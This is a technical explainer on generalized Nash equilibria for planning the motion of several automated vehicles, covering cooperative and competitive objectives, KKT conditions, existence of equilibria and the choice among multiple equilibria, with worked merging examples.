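# Generalized Nash equilibria in motion planning for several autonomous vehicles, with cooperative and competitive objectives compared

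## Why plan the motion of several cars as a game?

Motion planning means computing where a vehicle will go over the next few seconds and how fast it will travel. A car alone on the road is the only decision-maker. When a second automated car is nearby, each car's safe choices depend on the other's plan, since a gap in the traffic is free only if the other car stays out of it. Engineers therefore often treat the planning of several vehicles as a game, meaning a problem in which several decision-makers each have their own objective and the result for each depends on the choices of all. A common solution is a generalized Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no vehicle can gain by changing only its own plan within the limits that the others' plans leave it. Researchers have computed such equilibria for racing, merging and junctions without traffic lights.

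### Planning for one car

Burger, in *Interaction-Aware Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2022), distinguishes a path, which is a curve on the map without timing, from a trajectory, which also specifies the speed along the curve. Timing matters in traffic because cars whose paths cross can avoid a collision by reaching the crossing at different times.

A planner should consider only trajectories that the car can drive. A vehicle model defines these trajectories with equations that compute the car's state a moment later from its present state and control inputs. The simplest model in wide use treats the car as a point that can accelerate in any direction. This can be good enough on a motorway, but it fails for parking because it lets the car slide sideways. The kinematic bicycle model merges the two wheels on each axle into one. Its state consists of position, heading and speed $v$,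 and its inputs are the steering angle $\delta$ and the acceleration. The heading turns at the rate $v \tan(\delta)/l$, where $l$ is the distance between the axles.

The kinematic bicycle model leaves out tyre slip, so it predicts the same circle for a given steering angle at any speed. With axles 2.7 m apart and the front wheels turned by 5 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 31 m. Driving around it at 10 m/s takes a sideways acceleration of 3.2 m/s², which an ordinary car can manage on a dry road. At 20 m/s it takes 13 m/s², more than the acceleration of gravity, and an ordinary car would slide off. Racing needs a dynamic bicycle model, which adds the forces at the tyres. *Learning Two-agent Motion Planning Strategies from Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses the dynamic model for a race and the kinematic one for a junction.

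Many trajectories are drivable, and a cost function ranks them. It adds up a cost for each time step and a last cost for the state in which the plan ends:

$$J = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k) + \ell_N(x_N)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the input at that step, and $N$ the number of steps. The horizon is the length of time the plan covers, which is ten steps of 0.1 seconds in the controller of Kim and colleagues. The cost of each step grows with the distance from a reference line, the size of the inputs and abrupt changes in them. The final term represents everything that happens after the horizon.

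The car carries out only the first step of its plan, then measures where it and the others are and computes a new plan of the same length. Engineers call this receding-horizon planning or model predictive control. Replanning corrects errors ten times a second, which makes even a rough forecast usable, but a difficulty beyond the horizon can influence the plan only through the final term.

### Predicting first and planning second

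Usually, one module forecasts the motion of the surrounding vehicles, and a second module then plans the motion of the ego car (the car under the planner's control) around those forecasts, treating them as moving obstacles. Burger considers this a useful simplification for many traffic situations, but uses a merge onto a motorway to show where it fails. In light traffic, the ego car finds a gap in front of or behind the forecast position of the nearest vehicle and takes it. At rush hour, the forecast positions fill the lane and leave no collision-free trajectory onto the motorway, so the ego car slows down and stops at the end of the ramp.

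A human driver will edge towards a gap in the hope that somebody opens it. The chapter *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a car that starts nudging into the next lane causes the cars there to slow down. A forecast of the other cars' motion made in advance cannot account for that effect. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), argued that planning only to avoid getting in others' way tends to produce defensive driving that other people find hard to interpret.

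Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem, a name from work on robots in pedestrian crowds. The planner finds every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea to milder failures in thinner crowds, where a robot may be too cautious or too aggressive without stopping. One of its examples is a self-driving car that creeps across an intersection. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (2024) describes another symptom, oscillation, in which a robot's move surprises a person, the person reacts in a way the robot didn't forecast, and the two sidestep each other back and forth.

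Poor forecasts are one reason a planner may choose a wide detour or find no path at all. The further ahead the forecast extends, the larger the area in which another vehicle might be, until these areas together block the road. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) reports an argument from earlier work that even perfect forecasts of each individual would not solve the problem if the planner does not count on others to make room.

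A simulation by Kim and colleagues comes close to testing this with cars. Two vehicles start from rest at a junction without signals, one going straight on and one turning left across it. Each knows the other's route, receives the other's current plan without delay, and plans around it, but the plans include no agreement about who goes first. After six seconds the planners can no longer find a safe trajectory, and the emergency controller brakes both cars to a standstill, where they remain, blocking each other. The one-second planning horizon is partly responsible. A longer horizon could help, though it would require more computation, and the same predict-then-plan scheme can still end in gridlock even then.

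A game is one of several remedies. Another is contingency planning, in which the plan has branches for the different things another driver might do. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) addresses this approach. At a junction where the other driver may or may not stop, no fixed plan guarantees a quick and safe crossing, but with a branching plan the car can start forward and keep the option of braking. All of these remedies make the other driver's behaviour part of the planning problem.

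### Players, strategies and the Nash equilibrium

In game theory, the decision-makers are players, and a player's options are its strategies. Suppose a loaded lorry and a car approach a narrow junction from different sides, and each can go or yield. The table gives invented figures for the seconds each vehicle loses, with a collision counted as 100 seconds for each. The lorry loses more time than the car by yielding because it takes longer to regain speed.

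| Lorry | Car | Lorry's cost | Car's cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes | yields | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| yields | goes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| yields | yields | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| goes | goes | 100 | 100 | 200 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own strategy. The first row is an equilibrium because the lorry cannot do better than 0, and the car would raise its cost from 2 to 100 if it went as well. The second row is also an equilibrium by the same test. The row in which both yield is not, because the lorry could cut its cost from 6 to 0 by going. Two of the four outcomes are therefore equilibria, and the definition does not determine which of them the vehicles will reach.

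In symbols, with $a^i$ for the strategy of player $i$, $a^{-i}$ for the strategies of all the others and a star for the equilibrium, the condition is

$$J^i(a^{i*}, a^{-i*}) \le J^i(a^i, a^{-i*})$$

for every player $i$ and every strategy $a^i$ open to that player. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, state it in terms of rewards, with the inequality reversed. Their own illustration is a merge in which vehicle A earns 2 or 5 by yielding and 1 or 3 by accelerating, depending on whether vehicle B merges early or late. There A should yield whatever B does, and has no need to predict anything. Such dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic, as they point out, and the lorry and the car have none.

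In motion planning, a car has many more options than "go" and "yield". In *Homotopy-Guided Potential Games for Congestion-Aware Navigation* (2026), a typical formulation, each player chooses a sequence of control inputs over a finite horizon, and the vehicle model turns the sequence into a trajectory. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) describes how the ego car uses the solution of such a game. The other players' equilibrium trajectories serve as its forecast, and its own equilibrium trajectory is the best response to them. The car therefore predicts and plans in a single calculation, which it repeats in receding-horizon fashion. This calculation requires the other players' objectives, such as their target lane or desired speed, which the ego car usually has to guess.

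The ordinary Nash equilibrium also assumes that the actions available to each player don't depend on what the others choose. In the table, the lorry can go even when the car goes, and the crash is only penalized. A planner that forbids collisions outright would remove "go" from the lorry's options whenever the car goes. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that traffic rarely satisfies this assumption, because vehicles share safety constraints and road space. The generalized Nash equilibrium removes the assumption, so one vehicle's choice can limit the actions available to another.

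### Constraints and their prices

A constraint is a condition that a plan must satisfy, such as a speed limit or a minimum distance. For example, a single car might have the cost $(x-40)^2$, where $x$ is its position in metres at the end of the horizon. Without constraints, it would drive to 40 m. If another car will be standing there and the planner must keep the first car at least 6 m behind it, then $x \le 34$. The best remaining choice is $x = 34$, at a cost of 36.

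If the required distance shrank by 10 cm, the car could go to 34.1 m and the cost would fall by 1.19 to 34.81. For very small changes, the rate is exactly 12 units of cost per metre, which is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London explain the same quantity as a shadow price, the amount a firm would pay for one more unit of a scarce raw material, which for the car is road. In *ConvexOptimizationI-Lecture09*, a recorded Stanford lecture, Boyd stresses that this price is calculated on the assumption that the planner can rearrange everything else in the plan to use the extra room. He also shows how multipliers help compare constraints. If two constraints both bind, one with a multiplier of 10 and the other with 0.02, only the first is worth trying to relax.

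The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions combine the plan and its Lagrange multipliers in one set of equations and inequalities. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Duality* lists four conditions. First, the plan must satisfy every constraint. Second, no multiplier on an inequality may be negative. Third, a constraint with room to spare must have a multiplier of zero. For example, if the other car stood at 50 m, the limit would be 44 m, the planner would still choose 40 m, and raising the limit by a metre would not improve the plan. Fourth, the gradient of the objective and the gradients of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers, must sum to zero. In the example, this means $2(x-40) + \lambda = 0$, which gives $\lambda = 12$ at $x = 34$.

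Under some technical assumptions, every optimal plan satisfies these four conditions. In convex problems, any plan that satisfies them is also optimal. Convex roughly means that any blend of two permitted plans is also permitted and that the cost function has a single valley. Driving around another car is not a convex problem, because one safe plan passes on the left, another passes on the right, and their average hits the car. A trajectory that meets the KKT conditions may therefore be the best only among similar trajectories. With several players, each car has its own cost function and its own set of conditions, and an equilibrium must satisfy all the sets together.

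### Selfish, competitive and cooperative objectives

The designer chooses what a car's cost function rewards. Let $s^1$ and $s^2$ be the distances that two cars have covered along their routes at the end of the horizon. A selfish objective rewards car 1 for $s^1$ alone. A competitive objective rewards it for $s^1 - s^2$, its lead over the rival, and a cooperative objective rewards it for the sum $s^1 + s^2$. Kim and colleagues use the difference for racing and the sum for a junction. The rest of the cost, for comfort or for keeping to a line, can stay the same in all three.

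Suppose car 1 can brake a little, losing 1 m and holding car 2 back by 3 m. This is a gain of 2 under the competitive objective, a loss of 1 under the selfish objective, and a loss of 4 under the cooperative objective. If losing the same metre instead let car 2 advance by 3 m, only the cooperative objective would favour it. Intermediate settings are also possible. Burger describes a planner with a "selfishness factor" that sets the weight of the ego car's cost relative to the costs of others.

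The competitive progress terms of two cars sum to zero, since one car's lead is the other's deficit. *A Real-Time Generalized Nash Equilibrium Framework for Interaction-Aware Autonomous Driving* notes that merging and crossing are not zero-sum, because both drivers can benefit from the same outcome.

Lin and Tian call a driving game cooperative when the vehicles coordinate their actions towards a shared result, and non-cooperative when they act independently. Their distinction concerns who decides, whereas a cooperative objective concerns what a car's cost function rewards. Two cars can each have a cooperative objective and still choose their actions separately.

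In the lorry and car example, a single planner controlling both vehicles would compare the sums in the table and send the lorry first, for a total of 2. If each vehicle instead has the sum as its own objective but chooses only its own move, the outcome in which the lorry yields, with a total of 5, is still an equilibrium. The total would rise to 200 if only the lorry switched to going, and to 9 if only the car switched to yielding. To get from 5 to 2, both vehicles would have to switch at once.

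A third arrangement, which Burger calls coupled planning, falls between these two. Each car computes the best joint plan for everybody and carries out its own part, assuming the others will do the same. If all the cars compute the same joint plan, the result matches that of a single planner. A human driver may have a different goal, so some versions also track whether the driver is roughly following the joint plan.

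The gridlocked cars at the junction are an example of cars that choose separately. In Kim and colleagues' planners, the final term of each objective rewarded the combined progress of both cars. But each planner took the other car's progress from a fixed forecast, which its own choices could not change, and adding a constant to an objective does not change which plan is best. Each car therefore planned exactly as a selfish one would have, even though its objective was written as cooperative.

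## When is a set of trajectories a generalized Nash equilibrium?

Two automated cars, A and B, are merging into one lane from opposite sides. To keep the arithmetic small, let each car's plan be a single number, its position along the lane at the end of the horizon. A's target is 10 m and B's is 8 m, and each car pays half the square of its distance from its target:

$$J_A = \tfrac12 (x_A - 10)^2, \qquad J_B = \tfrac12 (x_B - 8)^2$$

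The cars must end at least 4 m apart, so $|x_A - x_B| \ge 4$. Since the targets are only 2 m apart, the cars cannot both reach them.

B's position does not appear in A's cost function and affects A only by ruling out part of the lane. If B ends at 7 m, A can only end at 3 m or less, or at 11 m or more, so it cannot reach its target. If B ends at 5 m, A can reach its target. The generalized Nash equilibrium (GNE) is the solution concept for problems like this, in which one player's choice can restrict the options available to another.

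### The formal definition

Let $M$ cars plan over $N$ steps. Car $i$ has the inputs $u^i$ and the vehicle model $x^i_{k+1} = f^i(x^i_k, u^i_k)$. Taking the others' plans $u^{-i}$ as given, it solves

$$\min_{u^i} \; J^i(u^i, u^{-i}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^i(u^i) \le 0, \quad h(u^i, u^{-i}) \le 0$$

*Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* (Pustilnik and Borrelli, 2025) separates private constraints from shared ones. The private constraints $g^i$, such as steering limits and the edges of the road, depend only on car $i$'s plan. The shared constraints $h$ depend on several cars' plans at once. For example, to keep cars $i$ and $j$ at least $d$ metres apart, $h$ contains the entry $d^2 - \|p^i_k - p^j_k\|^2$ for every step $k$, where $p^i_k$ is car $i$'s position at step $k$.

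Let $\Omega^i(u^{-i})$ be the feasible set of car $i$, meaning all its plans that satisfy both kinds of constraint when the others' plans are $u^{-i}$. A set of plans $u^*$ is a GNE if every car's plan lies in its own feasible set and

$$J^i(u^{i*}, u^{-i*}) \le J^i(u^i, u^{-i*}) \quad \text{for all } u^i \in \Omega^i(u^{-i*})$$

The generalized Nash condition differs from the ordinary one only in the set of alternatives available to each vehicle. *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007), a survey of the field, points out that the problem reduces to an ordinary Nash problem if that set does not depend on the other vehicles' plans.

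*Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games* (Zhang and Tsiotras, 2026) defines a weaker, local GNE, which requires the same inequality only for plans $u^i$ in some neighbourhood of $u^{i*}$. At a local equilibrium, no car can gain by slightly changing its own plan, though a large change might help.

The definition also leaves open which cars must satisfy the distance constraint. *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning* (Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes symmetrical constraints, which bind both cars, from asymmetrical ones, which bind only one. On a motorway, for example, a modeller may make the car behind responsible for not hitting the car in front. In the merging example, if only B has to keep the distance, A drives to its target at 10 m and B does best at 6 m. If only A has to keep it, B goes to 8 m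 and A to 12 m. When the constraint binds both cars, as it does from here on, there are many more equilibria.

### From markets to traffic

Economists developed the concept to describe markets. Debreu's *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952) deals with social systems in which the actions available to each agent depend on what everybody else does. Arrow and Debreu's *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1954) calls such a system an abstract economy. Arrow and Debreu needed it because consumers can buy only what their income covers at current prices, and other people's decisions determine those prices and may also determine part of that income. Similarly, a car in traffic can move only into the gaps that other vehicles leave.

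*Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (Rosen, 1965) considers games in which each player's constraints and payoff may depend on every player's strategy. Mathematicians now associate Rosen's name with the jointly convex case, in which one convex set of joint plans determines what every player may do. *A note on coupled constraint Nash games* (2022) compares this case with Arrow and Debreu's more general one, and *The generalized Nash game proposed by Rosen* (2023) proves that Rosen's existence theorem follows from Arrow and Debreu's.

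Economists did most of the work on generalized Nash equilibrium problems until about 1990, according to Facchinei and Kanzow, and the literature still has several names for the subject, including "social equilibrium problem" and "pseudo-game". The name "pseudo-game" reflects an objection that Ichiishi raised in a 1983 book. Each player in an abstract economy must know the others' strategies to know which of its own are allowed, so players who choose simultaneously can't be sure of satisfying a joint constraint. Ichiishi therefore accepted the model only as a tool for proving theorems.

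Facchinei and Kanzow consider this view too narrow. One of their counterexamples comes from broadband over telephone cables, where signals in neighbouring wires interfere with each other. Engineers model each wire as a player that minimizes its power while reaching a required data rate, but a single decision-maker computes the equilibrium and sets the power levels. A planner that computes the trajectories of all nearby cars is in a similar position, so Ichiishi's circularity is not a problem for its calculation. The problem returns when each car computes an equilibrium separately and follows its own trajectory from it.

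### The equilibria of the merging example

Suppose first that A goes ahead of B and neither car may change this passing order. The distance constraint becomes $x_A \ge x_B + 4$. A's best position is its target if B leaves enough room, and otherwise the nearest permitted point. The same holds for B, so

$$x_A = \max(10,\; x_B + 4), \qquad x_B = \min(8,\; x_A - 4)$$

An equilibrium satisfies both equations. If the gap were larger than 4 m, both cars would be at their targets, but the targets are only 2 m apart, so the gap is exactly 4 m. With $x_B = t$ and $x_A = t + 4$, the first equation requires $t + 4 \ge 10$ and the second requires $t \le 8$. Every $t$ from 6 to 8 therefore gives an equilibrium. At $t = 6$, A is at 10 m and B is at 6 m, and at $t = 8$, A is at 12 m and B is at 8 m.

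These plans remain equilibria if the cars may switch order. Under them, each car ends at most 2 m from its target. To drop behind B, A would have to end at $t - 4$, which is 6 to 8 m short of its target. To get ahead of A, B would have to end at $t + 8$, which is 6 to 8 m past its target.

Now let B go first, so that $x_B \ge x_A + 4$. The best responses within this order are $x_A = \min(10, x_B - 4)$ and $x_B = \max(8, x_A + 4)$. By the same argument, the gap is again 4 m. With $x_A = t$ and $x_B = t + 4$, A's equation requires $t \le 10$ and B's requires $t \ge 4$, so every $t$ from 4 to 10 gives a local equilibrium.

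Many of these plans are no longer equilibria once a car may switch between being ahead and being behind. A is now $10 - t$ metres short of its target. If it moved ahead of B, to $t + 8$, it would overshoot by $t - 2$ metres, so staying behind is at least as good only if $10 - t \le t - 2$, which means $t \ge 6$. B now overshoots its target by $t - 4$ metres. If it dropped behind A, to $t - 4$, it would be $12 - t$ metres short, so it has no reason to switch only if $t - 4 \le 12 - t$, which means $t \le 8$. Only the plans with $t$ from 6 to 8 are global equilibria.

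| A ends at | B ends at | A's cost | A's cost if it moved ahead | B's cost | B's cost if it dropped behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 8 m | 18 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| 6 m | 10 m | 8 | 8 | 2 | 18 |
| 7 m | 11 m | 4.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 8 m | 12 m | 2 | 18 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 m | 14 m | 0 | 32 | 18 | 2 |

In the first row, A could cut its cost from 18 to 2 by ending at 12 m. A planner that improves its trajectory in small steps may never reach that position, because every position between 4 and 12 m is too close to B.

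### When does an equilibrium exist?

The merging example has equilibria, but the definition does not guarantee that every game has one. Arrow and Debreu proved existence under conditions that later work has mostly tried to relax. Their proof requires each car to choose from a closed, bounded and convex set of plans. Whatever the others do, the car must have at least one permitted plan, and its permitted plans must form a convex set that changes continuously with the others' plans. The car's cost must be continuous and, for fixed plans of the others, quasi-convex in its own plan, meaning that the cost has a single valley.

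The usual proof that an equilibrium exists maps each joint plan to the set of the players' best responses to it. A joint plan is an equilibrium if it belongs to its own set of best responses. *Four Lectures on Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems in Finite Dimensions* (Pang, 2019) proves that such a plan exists using Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies under these conditions.

Facchinei and Kanzow give a two-player example in which the players' choices are unbounded. In a driving version of it, the first car's cost is lowest when it is level with the second, and the second car's cost is lowest when it is 1 m ahead of the first. On an endless road with no speed limit, no pair of positions minimizes both costs. If neither car can go beyond 100 m, both stopping at 100 m is an equilibrium. Real cars easily meet the boundedness condition because engines and brakes limit how far they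 can travel within the planning horizon. The requirement that each car always has a permitted plan is harder to guarantee, since the other cars may fill the lane.

Collision avoidance breaks the convexity condition, since the average of two safe plans on either side of another car can hit that car. As a result, A's best response in the merging example jumps from about 14 m, just ahead of B, to about 6 m, behind it, as B's final position moves past 10 m. Nonlinear steering equations can also break convexity, because the average of two drivable trajectories may not be drivable.

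A small racing game shows that an equilibrium can cease to exist when the feasible set is no longer convex. Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the sideways positions of a leading and a following car, from $-1$ at the left edge of the track to $1$ at the right. The follower minimizes $y_1 y_2$, which is lowest when the cars are on opposite sides. The leader minimizes $-y_1 y_2$, which is lowest when it blocks the follower by being on the same side. On an open track, both cars driving in the middle is an equilibrium. If a broken-down car in the middle forces each car to the far left or far right, there is no equilibrium, because the follower gains by switching when they are on the same side and the leader gains by switching when they are on opposite sides.

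Fixing the passing order restores convexity in the merging example, since $x_A \ge x_B + 4$ is a linear constraint. Facchinei and Kanzow remark that joint convexity is a strong assumption, likely to hold in practical problems only when the shared constraints are linear. *Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem* (Blagojević and Schütte, 2025) proves existence without the usual convexity assumptions by reducing the problem to whether two specially constructed maps agree at some point.

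Dreves and Gerdts (2017), in *A generalized Nash equilibrium approach for optimal control problems of autonomous cars*, described vehicles with differential equations and linked their problems through collision avoidance. They showed how to find normalized equilibria, in which all players have the same multiplier on each shared constraint, by solving one optimal control problem for all the vehicles together. From this reformulation they proved an existence result that allows nonconvex shared constraints. In some settings with additional convexity, they also showed that there are only a few normalized equilibria, or just one. They then computed a crossing scenario with different vehicle models and obtained reasonable results.

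The merging example illustrates why solving a single problem can be enough. The permitted pair of positions with the lowest sum $J_A + J_B$ is A at 11 m and B at 7 m, with a sum of 1. A's position doesn't enter B's cost, so any permitted move that lowered A's cost would also lower the sum. No permitted pair has a lower sum, so A cannot gain by moving, and neither can B. This argument doesn't require convexity, but it depends on how the cars' costs are built and finds only some of the equilibria.

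### First-order conditions and their limits

To compute an equilibrium, a solver usually replaces each car's optimization problem with its KKT conditions. Car $i$ has a vector of multipliers $\nu^i$ for its private constraints and another, $\lambda^i$, for the shared ones. Its Lagrangian adds the constraints, weighted by these prices, to its cost:

$$\mathcal{L}^i = J^i(u) + (\nu^i)^\top g^i(u^i) + (\lambda^i)^\top h(u)$$

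The KKT system of the game contains, for every car $i$, the conditions

$$\nabla_{u^i} \mathcal{L}^i = 0, \qquad 0 \le \nu^i \perp -g^i(u^i) \ge 0, \qquad 0 \le \lambda^i \perp -h(u) \ge 0$$

where the sign $\perp$ means that for each constraint, either the multiplier or the remaining slack is zero. Zhang and Tsiotras also keep the states as unknowns and give the equations of the vehicle model their own multipliers, which makes the system larger but easier to solve.

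Each car's gradient condition uses derivatives only with respect to its own inputs, and each car has its own multiplier for the shared constraint. In the merging example with A first, the conditions are $x_A - 10 - \lambda_A = 0$ and $x_B - 8 + \lambda_B = 0$, which give $\lambda_A = t - 6$ and $\lambda_B = 8 - t$. Neither multiplier may be negative, so $t$ must lie between 6 and 8, as before. At $t = 6$, A is at its target and its multiplier is 0, while B's objective would fall at a rate of 2 per metre if the required distance shrank.

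The KKT conditions have the same limits in the game as they do for a single car. Facchinei and Kanzow show that a solution of the KKT system is a GNE if every car's problem is convex given the others' plans. If the problems are nonconvex, a solution is only a candidate. With B first, the conditions give $\lambda_A = 10 - t$ and $\lambda_B = t - 4$, which are non-negative for every $t$ from 4 to 10. The plan with A at 4 m and B at 8 m therefore satisfies the system, although A would gain by moving ahead of B.

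A candidate may not even be a local equilibrium. Suppose B has stopped on a wide road, A must stay at least 4 m from B, and A's cost is half its squared distance from a target 10 m straight beyond B. Waiting 4 m directly behind B satisfies A's KKT conditions, because A cannot move forward and a very small sideways movement has no first-order effect on its cost. Yet if A slides 1 m to the side along the 4 m circle around B, its cost falls from 98 to about 96.7, and it keeps falling as A drives around B.

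A second-order condition rules out such plans by testing how the Lagrangian curves. An inequality constraint is active if the plan has no slack in it. Consider every direction $p$ in which car $i$ can change its plan without changing its active constraints to first order. If

$$p^\top \, \nabla^2_{u^i u^i} \mathcal{L}^i \; p > 0$$

for every such direction except zero, and for every car, then the candidate is a strict local GNE, meaning that any small permitted change strictly raises the cost of the car that makes it. This form assumes that every active inequality has a positive multiplier. For the car waiting behind B, the constraint $16 - \|p^A - p^B\|^2 \le 0$ has a multiplier of 1.75. The curvature in the sideways direction is $1 - 2 \times 1.75 = -2.5$, so the plan fails.

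The test uses only each car's own block of second derivatives and leaves out the cars' effects on one another. Zhang and Tsiotras report that fast solvers for vehicle games often skip it and accept any solution of the first-order conditions, though their own solver includes a numerical check. Pang calls a first-order solution a quasi-Nash equilibrium and uses a similar second-order test to decide whether it is a local equilibrium. Pang also gives conditions under which quasi-Nash equilibria exist in nonconvex games, but one of them restricts how the shared constraint functions may curve, and a minimum-distance constraint generally violates it.

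Passing the second-order test guarantees only a local equilibrium. In the one-lane merge with B first, each car chooses a single number and the distance constraint is active, so there is no direction $p$ left to test. Every plan with $t$ strictly between 4 and 10 therefore passes automatically, including those in which a car would do better by switching the passing order. Checking whether an equilibrium is global requires comparing the passing orders, as in the table.

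### Open-loop and feedback strategies

So far each car has chosen a complete sequence of inputs in advance, which is an open-loop strategy. When car $i$ considers a different plan, it treats the others' inputs as fixed. A feedback strategy is a rule $u^i_k = \pi^i_k(x_k)$ that sets each input based on the current state of all the cars. With feedback strategies, if car $i$ changes its first input, the state changes, and so do the others' later inputs.

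Laine and colleagues define a feedback equilibrium through a series of nested games. The steps remaining from each step and each possible state form a smaller game, and the players' rules at that step must give an equilibrium of that game. A car choosing its input now can therefore expect the others to respond later according to their equilibrium rules. With $N$ steps there are $N$ nested equilibrium problems, which makes a feedback equilibrium harder to compute than an open-loop one.

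Open-loop and feedback equilibria can differ. Suppose A settles its position first, and B sees it before choosing its own. In the open-loop game, A at 12 m and B at 8 m is still an equilibrium, because A takes B's position as fixed and can move no closer to it. In the feedback game, A can go to 10 m and rely on B to respond by stopping at 6 m, where B's cost is 2, rather than at 14 m, where it would be 18. A then has a cost of 0, the lowest possible, so this is the only feedback outcome. Open-loop planning ignores A's influence on B. Receding-horizon replanning lets the cars react to each other as they drive, but each new open-loop plan still treats the others' inputs as fixed.

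### What an equilibrium guarantees

Every GNE satisfies the shared constraints, so if all the cars carry out the same equilibrium and their vehicle models are accurate, they keep the required distance throughout the horizon. But a planner usually checks the distance only at the time steps, so it needs some margin for the movement in between. For example, two cars approaching each other at a combined speed of 20 m/s get 2 m closer in a tenth of a second.

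The definition does not require an equilibrium to divide the cost fairly. With A at 10 m and B at 6 m, A is at its target and B has a cost of 2. With A at 12 m and B at 8 m, the costs are reversed. Both are equilibria, and so is the even split at 11 m and 7 m, where each car has a cost of 0.5.

An equilibrium also doesn't have to be efficient. With A at 7 m and B at 11 m, the cars are in a global equilibrium, and each has a cost of 4.5. Reversing their order would lower each car's cost to 0.5, but the definition considers only changes by one car at a time. If A alone moved to 11 m, it would hit B, and at its nearest permitted position ahead of B, 15 m, its cost would be 12.5.

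The cars also need to agree on which equilibrium to follow. Suppose A's planner finds the equilibrium with A at 11 m and B at 7 m, while B's planner finds the one with A at 7 m and B at 11 m. Each car then drives its own part of a collision-free plan, but both head for 11 m. The cars can also end up too close when both planners put A first. If A follows the equilibrium with A at 10 m and B at 6 m, while B follows the one with A at 12 m and B at 8 m, the cars end at 10 m and 8 m, only half the required distance apart.

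## Why are there many equilibria, and which one does a planner pick?

In the merging example, the game has many equilibria, and the planners for A and B may pick different ones. The vehicles can then end up only 2 m apart, even though each carries out its part of a valid equilibrium. Some equilibria differ in the passing order. Others have the same order but differ in how much each vehicle does to keep the distance.

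If A goes first, B can end anywhere from 6 to 8 m, and A ends 4 m ahead of B. This range exists because each car has its own multiplier for the shared constraint. When the constraint is active, the KKT conditions have four unknowns ($x_A$, $x_B$, $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$) but only three equations (one gradient condition for each car, plus the 4 m gap). This leaves one quantity free to vary, as long as neither multiplier becomes negative.

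Realistic plans have more free quantities. If $M$ cars share an active constraint, each car has its own multiplier for it, so up to $M-1$ quantities are free. Each further active constraint can add up to $M-1$ more. Two cars that drive at the minimum allowed distance for three time steps can therefore have three free quantities.

The different passing orders come from the shape of the distance constraint. A series of small permitted changes cannot lead from A at 11 m and B at 7 m to the reverse, because the cars would have to drive through each other. Three cars can merge into one lane in 6 orders and five cars in 120, although some orders may contain no equilibrium.

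### Rosen's normalized equilibrium

Rosen introduced a way to single out one equilibrium from a continuous range. Each player $i$ receives a positive weight $r_i$, and the multipliers on the shared constraints must satisfy

$$r_1 \lambda^1 = r_2 \lambda^2 = \dots = r_M \lambda^M$$

With equal weights, all players have the same multiplier on each shared constraint, and this is what most engineers mean by a normalized equilibrium.

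In the merging example with A first, the multipliers are $t-6$ for A and $8-t$ for B. They are equal at $t=7$, which puts A at 11 m and B at 7 m, for a total cost of 1. With B first, the multipliers are $10-t$ and $t-4$, which are also equal at $t=7$. This puts A at 7 m and B at 11 m, for a total cost of 9. Normalization therefore gives one equilibrium for each order, but it doesn't determine the order.

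Rosen's proof that a normalized equilibrium exists for every choice of positive weights assumes that the set of joint plans is convex, closed and bounded, and that some joint plan satisfies the constraints with room to spare. Uniqueness requires a further condition, roughly that each player's marginal cost depends more strongly on its own choice than on the other players' choices. The merging example meets these requirements once the merging order is fixed and the lane has finite length.

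Rosen also modeled how players might reach such an equilibrium by all adjusting their plans at the same time. Suppose A starts at 12 m and B at 8 m. A's target is 2 m behind it, but A has no room to move back, and B is already at its target. With equal weights in Rosen's model, A's incentive to move back shifts both cars back together until they reach 11 m and 7 m, where it equals B's incentive to move forward. The model thus assumes that B backs up to make room for A. If each car optimized only its own plan, both would stay at 12 m and 8 m, because that is already an equilibrium.

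### Why solvers often return equal multipliers

Mathematicians often find normalized equilibria by solving a variational inequality. Let $F(x)$ be the list of every car's cost gradient with respect to its own plan, and let $X$ be the set of all joint plans that satisfy the constraints. The variational inequality asks for a joint plan $x^*$ in $X$ such that

$$F(x^*)^\top (x - x^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in X$$

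The left side adds up the first-order changes in each car's cost caused by its own part of the move from $x^*$ to $x$. A quasi-variational inequality has the same form but compares $x^*$ only with plans that each car could adopt while the others keep theirs.

At 12 m and 8 m, moving both cars back together lowers A's cost at a rate of 2 per metre and leaves B's unchanged to first order. This equilibrium therefore does not solve the variational inequality, but it does solve the quasi-variational inequality, because A cannot move back alone and B cannot lower its cost by moving.

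Papers on vehicle games sometimes confuse quasi-variational inequalities with ordinary variational inequalities. Pustilnik and Borrelli, for example, write that reformulating a game as a quasi-variational inequality reduces its solutions to the normalized one. However, *Parametrized Variational Inequality Approaches to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Shared Constraints* (Nabetani, Tseng and Fukushima, 2011) shows that for convex problems the quasi-variational inequality describes every generalized Nash equilibrium, while the ordinary variational inequality keeps only those with equal multipliers. It draws on *On generalized Nash games and variational inequalities* (Facchinei, Fischer and Piccialli, 2007), which showed that a variational inequality yields an equilibrium for a large class of games and analysed which equilibria it finds.

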